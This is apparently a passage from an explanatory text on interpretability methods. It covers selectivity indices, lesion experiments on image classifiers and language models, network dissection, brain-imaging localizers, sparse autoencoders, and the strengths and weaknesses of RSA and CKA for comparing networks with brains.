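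Most artificial networks do not need to be shown the same input repeatedly, but researchers studying responses to a category still have to average over examples, because two photographs of dogs can produce very different activations. In a convolutional network, many units apply the same weights at different positions in the image. Researchers usually treat such a group, called a feature map, as one unit and average its activation over all positions.

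### The selectivity index

Categories have no natural order, so researchers often summarise the responses in one number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

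Suppose that unit P has an average of 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for other classes, while unit Q has averages of 0.55 and 0.45. Their selectivities are

P: (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8

Q: (0.55 − 0.45) / (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.1

Now suppose that the network answers "dog" whenever

w_P · P + w_Q · Q > 5

and that training has left it with the weights w_P = 0 and w_Q = 10. If both units always respond at their averages, the total is 5.5 for dogs and 4.5 for everything else, so the network is always right. Removing P makes no difference, because nothing downstream reads it. Setting Q to zero makes the total zero for every image, and the network never answers "dog" again. The index depends only on a unit's responses, while the effect of a lesion also depends on the weights that lead out of the unit.

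A unit with a low index can still be informative. For example, if there are ten equally common classes and a unit responds at 0.9 to five of them and not at all to the others, its μ_rest is 0.4 and its selectivity is only 0.38. But its response halves the number of possible classes, which provides one bit of information. A unit that responds to a single class has a selectivity of 1 but provides 0.47 bits on average, because its response usually rules out only one class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, repeated their analyses with a measure of information, and got similar results.

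### Experiments on image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity with the damage caused by removing it in three networks: a small one that recognised handwritten digits, an 11-layer one trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet (a much larger set with 1,000 classes). To measure the damage, they set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much worse the network performed on new images.

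In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units made almost no difference. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, made units less selective but more informative about the classes. They concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading, and that such units might harm a network. They did not test selectivity for simpler features such as textures or edges.

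Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the lesions in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 types of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50%.

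Both sets of results can be right because overall accuracy is an average. If there are C classes with equal numbers of test images, and d_c is the drop for class c, then

overall drop = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_C) / C

A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted the overall drop, but found that it predicted the largest drop in any single class well. That largest drop was above 10% for more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer.

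The largest of 365 drops will look impressive partly by chance, particularly with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing a unit with removing a random direction, meaning a random weighted combination of units. Removing a random direction did less damage to individual classes, so the specialisation was real. They also tried to predict from a unit's responses which class its removal would damage most. The best single measure picked the right class 38.67% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for guessing among 365 classes, but it was still wrong in most cases.

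The training method affects how specialised the units become. Zhou and colleagues trained one network with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Removing a single unit from that network did much less damage to its accuracy on any one class.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that a lesion only tests what happens when a network loses a unit it has learned to use. It cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. They investigated this by changing the training objective to

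loss = classification error − α · S

where S is the average selectivity of the network's units, leaving out the output layer. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. The table shows results for a network called ResNet18, trained on a set of small photographs.

| Setting of α | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
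| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from normal training |
| +5 | Raised | About 25% |

In a second network, reducing average selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, even at the weakest setting tested.

A network might satisfy the new objective by spreading its selectivity across combinations of units, where the index cannot detect it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity had fallen too. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it stayed about the same at every setting. Selectivity may be hard to avoid in layers close to the output, because the next steps have to separate the classes.

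Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network can learn to classify images with much less selectivity than it would normally develop. A normally trained network may still depend on its selective units, just as DETR came to depend on an encoder that its developers could leave out before training, so this result is compatible with the damage that Zhou and colleagues found when they removed the bed unit. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important early in training, which lesions of a finished network would not reveal.

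### Naming units and then manipulating them

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a method called network dissection to give units names. The researcher shows the network images in which people have outlined objects, parts, textures and so on, and marks the areas where a unit is most active. The score for each concept is

IoU = area of overlap / total area covered by either

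If a unit is active over 40 pixels, a lamp covers 50, and 20 pixels belong to both, the score is 20/70, or 29%. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest score.

Many of these matches are loose. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the best matches in the original 2017 work on network dissection scored only about 30%. Even in the network described as the most interpretable, only a small fraction of units scored above 4% for any concept. The 2023 paper adds that a good match would still not show whether the network uses the unit for that concept.

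Bau and colleagues studied networks that classify images and networks that generate them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite this work as evidence that some interpretable units do have a causal role, because manipulating those units changed the networks' behaviour. An image generator allows a particularly clear test, because switching off a unit labelled "tree" should remove trees from the picture and leave the buildings alone. A drop in average accuracy is a much less specific prediction, since many kinds of damage would cause one.

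### Localizers borrowed from brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. To find a region that responds to faces, a researcher runs a test called a localizer, which compares each voxel's response to faces with its response to other images, such as objects or scenes. The control condition should share everything with the main condition except the ability being studied, so that subtracting the control response removes whatever the two have in common.

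In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and co-workers applied the idea to language models, picking out units with a test that normally finds the language areas of the human brain. Removing those units significantly impaired the models on language tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). *The LLM Language Network* also included preliminary results for mathematics and for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe.

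In August 2025, Jamaa and colleagues tested those two abilities in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Their localizer for theory of mind compared ten stories about a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. For example, after somebody moves keys from a table, another person may still think they are there, or an old photograph may still show them there. Both kinds of story require the reader to track outdated information, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. The localizer for mathematics compared hard sums with easy ones.

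The team ranked the units by the localizer and removed 1% of them by setting them to zero. They removed the top-ranked units, the bottom-ranked units or a random selection, repeating the random selection 15 times for each model. Removing the top group did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any of the six tests, although it should have done the most damage if the localizer had found the units that a task depends on. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom group did significantly more damage. On all three tests of theory of mind, removing the units found with sums lowered performance more than removing those found with stories about beliefs.

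Ranking units always produces a top 1%, even if none of them has anything to do with the task. In a model with 100,000 units, about 1,000 would pass a 1% significance test by chance, and 20 stories is a small sample for telling them apart from the rest. The bottom group may also have been a poor control. Jamaa and colleagues describe it as the units with the lowest activation, but the layer outputs they recorded can be negative. If "lowest" meant most negative, some of these units were far from inactive, and setting them to zero was a large change.

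These problems make the test less conclusive about whether language models have units for theory of mind, but they don't show that the localizer can find such units. Two of the localizer's original developers, AlKhamissi and Martin Schrimpf, were among the researchers who reported the failure, and they recommend larger and more varied sets of stimuli.

Lesions have given clearer support for selectivity when the ability is narrower. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes lesioning neurons in the language model Llama-3 that were chosen for their link to a part of speech, and reports how often the part of speech changed afterward.

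| Part of speech | Chosen neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

Removing random neurons is a useful control, but it does not show whether the damage is specific. A researcher would also have to remove the verb neurons and check that the network can still process nouns.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and co-workers, 2026) includes that kind of comparison. The model's units are laid out on a sheet, with face-selective units clustered together, much as they are in the brain. Suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired face recognition. The team also suppressed regions selective for bodies, scenes and objects, and concluded that face recognition depended on the face region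 in particular. When they pushed 15% of the face-selective units towards their "face" state, the model's output indicated a face for nearly every image. This is good evidence that selectivity matched function in that model. But the layout may cause functions to cluster, so an ordinary network might not give the same result.

Neuroscientists have comparable evidence for the brain. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which silencing or electrically stimulating face-selective areas altered face perception. They add that such experiments show that these areas take part in face perception, but don't show what the areas compute.

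Finding face-selective units in a network does not show that they resemble those in the brain either. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, gave 35 trained vision networks the same localizer images as people in a scanner. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded more strongly to faces than to every other category, by a strict statistical threshold. All the trained networks had selective units for faces, bodies and scenes, while none of 20 untrained ones met the criterion for all three. But different localizer images picked out very different units in the same network. The face-selective units' responses to human and animal faces also differed more than those of the brain's face area.

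Dipani and Ratan Murty then used the networks to predict the response of each voxel, with a formula of the form

predicted response = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations of units in one layer. They fitted the weights on 485 images and tested the predictions on 515 others. Leaving out all the category-selective units had little effect, and using only those units made the predictions substantially worse. Hu and colleagues cite the study as showing that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task. That goes beyond the test, because Dipani and Ratan Murty removed units from a formula for predicting brain activity and not from a network performing its own task.

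### "Hallucination neurons"

Language models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. Gao and co-workers reported that the activity of a very small set of units, which they named H-neurons, both indicates and influences this behaviour. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues examined the claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), using two models with 348,160 feed-forward units each.

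The researchers asked the model each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They trained a classifier to use the units' activity to predict which group a question belonged to. Training penalized the sum of the absolute values of the classifier's weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The units with non-zero weights were the H-neurons.

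This kind of penalty has a known weakness when units are strongly correlated. Suppose that two units always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on that signal. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all make the same predictions and cost the same penalty:

|w₁| + |w₂| = 1

With real data, slight differences between the units determine which one gets the weight, and the other gets none. Penalizing the squares of the weights would split the weight equally between them, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0².

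Cavus and colleagues counted the H-neurons that had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unit outside the selected set. They also repeated the selection on resampled data and measured the overlap, which is the number of units in both selections divided by the number in either. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

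| Questions | H-neurons | Detection score | H-neurons with a close substitute | Overlap between selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 10 | 0.820 | 7 | 0.47 |
| Biomedicine | 8 | 0.974 | 8 | 0.69 |
| Web searches | 4 | 0.628 | 4 | 0.45 |

The units carry a signal about wrong answers, and it is very strong for biomedical questions. But 19 of the 22 units had a close substitute, and no unit appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question. The classifier selected some of many good indicators, so other units in the model also hold this information.

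The lesion results are weaker than the detection results. Switching off the H-neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on the trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues found this drop statistically significant and say that switching off random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce it, but they list a value of 0.482 for the random neurons. If this is an accuracy, like the figures beside it, switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by more than half as much as switching off the H-neurons.

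The direction of the effect is also odd, because switching off units that produced hallucinations should have made the model more accurate. One possible reason is that the selection kept every unit with a non-zero weight, whether it was more active before wrong answers or before right ones. Switching off a mixture of the two could raise or lower accuracy.

### Weak and mixed selectivity

Low selectivity in single units need not mean that a population represents a category poorly. Take unit Q, with its averages of 0.55 and 0.45, and suppose that its activation varies around them with a standard deviation of 0.2. A researcher who guesses the class from this unit alone, drawing the line at 0.5, will be wrong about 40% of the time. Now add up N units like it that vary independently. The difference between the two classes grows with N, but the standard deviation grows only with √N, so

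separation = (N · 0.1) / (√N · 0.2) = 0.5 · √N standard deviations

With 64 units the separation is 4 standard deviations, and the error falls to about 2%. Removing any one of the 64 barely changes the error, though the population as a whole is essential.

In other cases a unit responds to a combination of conditions and seems untuned when researchers look at one condition at a time. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and co-workers described it in neurons recorded from monkeys doing memory tasks. The neurons were in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and short-term memory. According to Hu and colleagues, the researchers could still identify the details of the task from the population's activity after excluding the neurons that were selective for individual details.

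A small example shows how this is possible and why mixed selectivity is useful. Let A be 1 if the animal saw a red picture and 0 if it saw a green one. Let B be 1 if the task is to pick the same picture and 0 if it is to pick the other one. A neuron M fires only when exactly one of A and B is 1.

| A | B | M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four cases are equally common, M's average response is 0.5 for both red and green, so its selectivity for colour is zero. Its selectivity for the task is also zero. But anyone who knows B can work out A from M.

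Neuron M also makes a later calculation easier. Suppose the correct choice is red when A and B are equal, and green otherwise. No weighted sum of A and B with a single threshold gives the right choice in all four cases, but a single connection from M is enough. A researcher who discarded every neuron with a flat tuning curve would discard M. A population of neurons with many different mixtures lets later neurons calculate many such rules by adding up their inputs.

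### From units to directions

Findings like these led researchers to look for meaning in directions, like the ones that Oskin removed from a layer's output, as well as in single units. In the space of activations x, each unit is one axis, and a direction u is any weighted combination of units. Its activity is

x · u = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + xₙuₙ

A direction in activation space can separate two classes whose activations overlap in every individual unit. For example, two units might each respond to the brightness of an image and, slightly, to the animal in it.

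| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dark | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cat, bright | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Dog, dark | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Dog, bright | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

Each unit has a selectivity of 0.2. Unit 1 is more active for a bright dog than for a dark cat, so its activation alone does not identify the animal. The difference between the two units' activations always identifies the animal.

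Even if any direction can carry meaning, single units in image networks have some special status. Zhou, Sun and co-workers found that lesions along the units' own axes damaged particular classes more than lesions along random directions did. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, had already found that units matched human concepts better than random combinations of them did. But random directions are a weak baseline, so neither comparison rules out that a well-chosen direction would be better than any unit.

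Whether a network treats its units as special depends partly on where they are. In the residual stream of a transformer, later parts mostly read the list x through weighted sums, Wx. If R is a rotation of the space and Rᵀ undoes it, then

Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx)

so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and have a network with exactly the same behaviour but different activations on every axis. (The rescaling steps need a small adjustment too.) Inside a feed-forward block this does not work, because the nonlinear function f acts on each unit separately, and rotating before f gives a different result from rotating after it.

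This may be one reason the localizers for theory of mind and mathematics did poorly. Jamaa and colleagues selected units from the outputs of whole layers, where the axes differ little from any other direction, and they suggest looking inside the layers as well. But this cannot be the full explanation, because AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same kind of unit for their more successful language localizer.

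To find useful directions, many researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large collection of directions d₁ to d_m, usually many more than there are units, and rewrites each list of activations as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

with nearly all of the amounts f equal to zero for any given input. The hope is that each direction will correspond to one recognisable feature of the text, even where single units respond to a confusing mixture.

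Recent work suggests that researchers may have given up on units too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that feed-forward units allow explanations about as compact as those based on sparse autoencoders. On a standard test of whether a model matches verbs to their subjects, as in "the keys are", a circuit of about 100 units was enough to control the model's behaviour. When a question required the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of units encoded single steps, such as finding the state. Steering these units changed the model's answer.

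Arora and colleagues chose their units using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each unit would alter the output, rather than by what the units respond to. Gradients take account of the weights leading out of a unit as well as its activity, so the result is compatible with the finding that selectivity is a poor guide to importance. About 100 units is a small fraction of a language model but still a population, and each step may depend on several of them.

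Hu and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders do not give a unique set of directions, so two researchers can divide the same activity into different features. They cite work in which retraining the autoencoder changed individual features but left the larger subspaces those features occupied much the same. They recommend treating the choice between units, directions and larger populations as a hypothesis to test. For example, a researcher who finds a selective unit can remove it and check whether the rest of the population still carries the same information.

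## Do similar patterns of response mean that two systems compute in the same way?

A unit or direction in one network has no obvious counterpart in another network, let alone in a brain. A researcher who wants to know whether an image network processes pictures as a monkey does therefore cannot compare unit 1 with neuron 1. Pairing neurons is difficult even within a species. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) note in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that the estimated number of neurons in the neocortex can differ between two people by up to a factor of two. Recordings also differ, since some are of single cells and others of whole voxels.

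In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed RSA, which avoids the need to pair units by comparing tables of dissimilarities.

### From responses to a single score

The experimenter shows both systems the same n stimuli and records a response pattern for each, meaning a list of the activations or firing rates of all the recorded units. Next, for each system separately, the experimenter calculates how different the patterns are for every pair of stimuli. A common measure is

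dissimilarity = 1 − correlation between the two patterns

which is 0 if the patterns rise and fall together perfectly, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are exact opposites. These values form the dissimilarity matrix. It has one row and one column per stimulus, zeros on the diagonal, and n(n − 1)/2 different entries, so 100 stimuli give 4,950. Finally, the experimenter lists the entries of each matrix in the same order and correlates the two lists. That correlation is the RSA score.

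The last step doesn't use the individual units, so one system can have a hundred of them and the other a million. MRC CBU's *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience by analyzing representational similarity*, a page from a Cambridge brain research unit, lists comparisons between people, between brain regions, and between humans and monkeys, all of which are hard to make otherwise. One of the matrices can also come from behaviour, such as how often people confuse two pictures.

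Noise needs some care. It pushes measured patterns apart, so two stimuli with identical true responses will still seem to differ. If the experimenter has two independent sets of measurements, A and B, a better estimate of the squared distance between stimuli 1 and 2 is

d² = (x₁ᴬ − x₂ᴬ) · (x₁ᴮ − x₂ᴮ)

where x₁ᴬ is the pattern for stimulus 1 in set A, and so on. The errors in the two sets are unrelated, so their product averages out to zero. The correlation measure has a further weakness: if a brain area does not respond to two stimuli at all, both patterns are pure noise, their correlation is near zero, and the stimuli come out as very different.

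### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers who compare artificial networks often use a close relative of RSA called centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Let X be a table with one row for each stimulus and one column for each unit of the first system, and Y the same for the second. After subtracting each column's average, the simplest version is

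CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a table M. The numerator looks as if it compares units with units, but it equals something else. Multiply the patterns for two stimuli entry by entry and add up the products, and you have a measure of how similar they are in one system. Do this for every pair of stimuli in both systems, multiply the corresponding similarities and add them up, and the result is ‖YᵀX‖². The denominator scales the score to lie between 0 and 1. According to *System identification of neural systems* (2023), linear CKA is equivalent under certain conditions to a form of RSA that corrects for the overlap between distances that share a stimulus.

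CKA stays the same if the whole set of activations is rotated or if every activation is multiplied by the same number, but it changes if some units are scaled up more than others. Older measures, such as canonical correlation analysis, ignore unequal scaling too, because they are unaffected by any reversible weighted recombination of the units. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure gives the same score to every layer that has at least as many units as there are stimuli and whose response patterns are linearly independent.

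They also tested the measures by training ten convolutional networks of the same design, starting from different random weights, then taking a layer from one network and looking for the most similar layer in another. If a measure works, that should be the layer at the same depth.

| Measure | Found the corresponding layer |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Measures based on canonical correlation | 1.4% to 15.1% |

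All the measures did reasonably well with transformers, so the gap is not general. The test also relies on the assumption that layers at the same depth do the same job, which is plausible for networks of one design, but nobody had checked it independently.

### The same calculation with different distances

A small example shows what these scores can miss. Two units respond to three stimuli with the activation pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A later unit adds the two activations, each with a weight of 1, so it outputs 1, 1 and 2.

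Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the patterns to (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). Both units' tuning changes. The first unit used to respond equally to stimuli 1 and 3, and now responds positively to 1, negatively to 2 and not at all to 3. But the straight-line distances between the patterns stay the same.

Alternatively, we could triple the first unit's activation and divide its outgoing weight by three. The patterns are then (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1), and the weights are 1/3 and 1, but the outputs are still 1, 1 and 2. In a network whose units turn negative totals into zero, tripling the unit's incoming weights and bias triples its activation for every input, so dividing its outgoing weight by three keeps the network's output exactly the same.

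| | Distance between 1 and 2 | Between 1 and 3 | Between 2 and 3 | Correlation with the original distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First unit tripled | 3.16 | 1 | 3 | 0.56 |

The size of the drop depends on the measure. Correlating the ranks of the distances gives 0.87, and CKA gives 0.85. None of the measures gives 1, even though the two networks are equivalent.

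The opposite error, in which two networks match but compute differently, is just as easy to construct. If both networks keep the original patterns, but the later unit reads only the first unit in one network and only the second in the other, its outputs are 1, 0, 1 in the first network and 0, 1, 1 in the second. The responses being compared are identical, so every measure gives a perfect match.

A match means that the relative distances between responses to the same set of stimuli are similar in the two systems. The systems may still respond to different properties of the stimuli or use the responses differently afterwards. If the distances don't match, the calculations may or may not differ.

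Kornblith and colleagues answer the tripling example by arguing that scale should count, because training is sensitive to it and because networks trained from different random weights develop similar patterns along the directions in which their activity varies most. If training rarely triples one unit's responses while leaving the others unchanged, a measure that is sensitive to such a change will rarely be wrong. Their evidence for this consistency comes mostly from networks of similar design, and it is less clear whether it holds when the designs differ.

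### Recurrent networks with similar dynamics

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan and co-workers trained many recurrent networks of several designs on three tasks: storing the latest signal on each input channel, producing a sine wave, and adding up one of two inputs depending on the context. They compared the networks using CKA and a measure based on canonical correlation. On both measures, the networks clustered by design, as if each design had its own solution.

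The team also studied how the networks' states change over time. A recurrent network calculates its next state from the present one and the input:

h(t + 1) = F(h(t), input)

A fixed point is a state h that the network's update rule F leaves unchanged when no new input arrives. A network that has to store three binary digits, for example, needs eight resting states, and each new signal should move it from one to another. When researchers mapped the fixed points and the transitions between them, the maps often matched across networks of different designs. The eight resting states might lie at the corners of a cube in one network and at the corners of a long, skewed box in another. The distances between the states differ, but each signal leads to the equivalent corner.

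Some of that agreement was unavoidable, since no network could store three digits in fewer than eight states. The paths between the states are less constrained, so agreement there is more informative. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) cites the result as a reason to think that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, so in such cases it discusses only how the scores vary, not how high they are.

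### Early matches with the visual cortex

RSA became popular for comparing networks with brains because of the high scores it produced. Kriegeskorte, Kiani, Bandettini and colleagues had used it in 2008 to compare humans with monkeys. They showed both species the same pictures in random order and measured responses in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. They used brain scans for the humans and electrodes for the monkeys. The two matrices were strikingly similar. In both species, responses to animate and inanimate things differed more than, for example, responses to human faces and human bodies.

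In 2014, Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte compared the inferior temporal cortex (IT) with a range of computer models and found that a deep network trained on labelled photographs matched it best. Models trained without labels did worse. Other teams soon reported similar results, and some researchers drew strong conclusions. Kriegeskorte wrote that such networks are not biologically detailed but learn internal representations "highly similar" to those in IT. Radoslaw Cichy and co-workers found a correspondence with human brain recordings and concluded that the brain's visual hierarchy arises from the demands of categorizing objects.

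In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues quote both passages and argue that RSA cannot support them. They add that many researchers use "similar representations" only as shorthand for similar distances.

### Networks that recognise a single pixel

They object that two systems can have matching matrices while responding to different properties, if those properties go together in the stimuli. For example, balloons and light bulbs are both round and glossy, while dogs are neither. A system that responds only to shape and one that responds only to gloss will both put the balloon near the light bulb and far from the dog.

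Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and measured the distances between its responses to the ten classes. They then chose a position in the image for each class, so that the distances between positions followed the distances between responses. They added a single coloured pixel to every training image at the position for its class and trained a second network on these images. The second network learned to use only the pixel. It classified images perfectly with the pixel and was close to guessing without it.

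On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained ones. The scores were much lower when the team placed the pixels so that the distances between them were unrelated or inversely related to the first network's distances. All these networks relied on one pixel and differed only in where it was, so the high score came from the arrangement of the stimuli.

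The team then repeated the experiment using existing recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT). They positioned a small patch on each picture according to the monkeys' dissimilarity matrix and trained a network that relied entirely on the patch. Its similarity score with the monkeys equalled that of a network trained on ordinary photographs.

The monkeys, however, had seen the original pictures without the patches, and when the patch network was given those same pictures, its score was low. An ordinary RSA study uses the same images for both systems, so it would have detected this difference. Dujmović and colleagues also had to choose the patches' positions to fit the monkeys' data, which could hardly happen by accident. They addressed this second objection with another experiment, in which they placed the pixels by category alone: inanimate things near the top, animate ones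 near the bottom, humans to the left and animals to the right. They report that misleadingly high scores are plausible with this kind of arrangement too. This result is more worrying because real pictures have the same structure. Cats resemble dogs more than aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that used any one of these would produce roughly the right matrix.

### Features that a network uses but hardly shows

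Even without confounded stimuli, a score can reflect only a fraction of what a system does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses small networks trained to report two independent facts about each input. The easy fact could be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one was a highly nonlinear function of them. The networks learned both perfectly, even for inputs they had not seen. In the last layer before the output, the easy fact accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%.

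This has a large effect on comparisons. Suppose one network carries both signals, with variances E and H, and ignore the rest of its activity. Its CKA with a network that carries only the easy signal is

E / √(E² + H²)

and with a network that carries only the hard signal it is the same expression with H on top.

| Strength of the two signals | Match with easy-only network | Match with hard-only network |
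|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Easy one ten times stronger | 0.995 | 0.10 |

The network in the second row does both tasks without error, yet it looks almost identical to a network that does only one of them and almost unrelated to a network that does only the other. Lampinen and colleagues show the same effect when they use RSA to compare trained networks. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look particularly similar even to each other.

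The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more of the activity. The gap narrowed when the networks learned the hard feature first, but it did not disappear, because a nonlinear function can also be calculated in several ways. For example, two networks with two hidden units each can calculate "exactly one of A and B is 1" differently. The first network has a unit for "A or B" and a unit for "A and B", and subtracts the "A and B" unit from the "A or B" unit. The second has units for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and adds them.

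| A, B | Hidden units, first network | Hidden units, second network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first network's hidden activations are identical for the two middle inputs and different for the outer two, while the second network's are identical for the outer two and different for the middle two. The networks always give the same output, but the distances between their hidden activations over the six pairs of inputs have a correlation of −0.79. No formula could translate either network's hidden activations into the other's, because each network loses a distinction that the other keeps.

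Researchers often estimate the noise ceiling, the limit on how well a model could match a brain, from how well one person's brain activity matches another's. They attribute the remaining differences to noise. Lampinen and colleagues argue that if people solve part of a problem in incompatible ways, some of those differences are part of the solution, so a model could reach the ceiling and still lack that part.

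Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. Every intermediate result is scrambled and has no recognisable pattern, yet the final answer is correct once decrypted. This proves that a system can perform a calculation without leaving readable traces in its activity. The technique is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may hint at why networks and brains tend towards simpler formats.

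Interventions help only partly. A researcher can manipulate an easy feature and confirm that behaviour depends on it, but researchers usually manipulate features that such analyses have already found. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting instead from a full description of the behaviour and asking which parts the known features fail to explain. In the networks with two tasks, this would quickly show that the known features were incomplete.

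### What RSA does well

Most of these problems come from inferring too much from a high score on a convenient set of pictures, and defenders of RSA can point out that experimenters are free to choose stimuli that test specific hypotheses. If the question is whether a brain area responds to shape or to gloss, comparing a glossy balloon with a live dog can't answer it, because both hypotheses predict a large distance between the responses. Adding a matte balloon and a polished metal dog distinguishes the two hypotheses.

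| Pair | Distance if only shape counts | Distance if only gloss counts |
|---|---|---|
| Glossy balloon, live dog | 1 | 1 |
| Glossy balloon, matte balloon | 0 | 1 |
| Glossy balloon, metal dog | 1 | 0 |
| Matte balloon, live dog | 1 | 0 |
| Matte balloon, metal dog | 1 | 1 |
| Live dog, metal dog | 0 | 1 |

The two columns have a correlation of −0.5, so an area cannot fit both well. The researcher also doesn't need to know what any neuron does, or to fit thousands of weights that could make a poor model look good. A third property, such as colour, could still explain the result, and the experiment can't exclude it until someone thinks of it. This is an ordinary limit on experiments, so RSA is still a sound way to choose between stated hypotheses, though a poor way to discover new ones.

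Comparisons of distances have also led to correct predictions. Kornblith and colleagues made an image network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, and found with CKA that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. This suggested that those layers contributed nothing. To check, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

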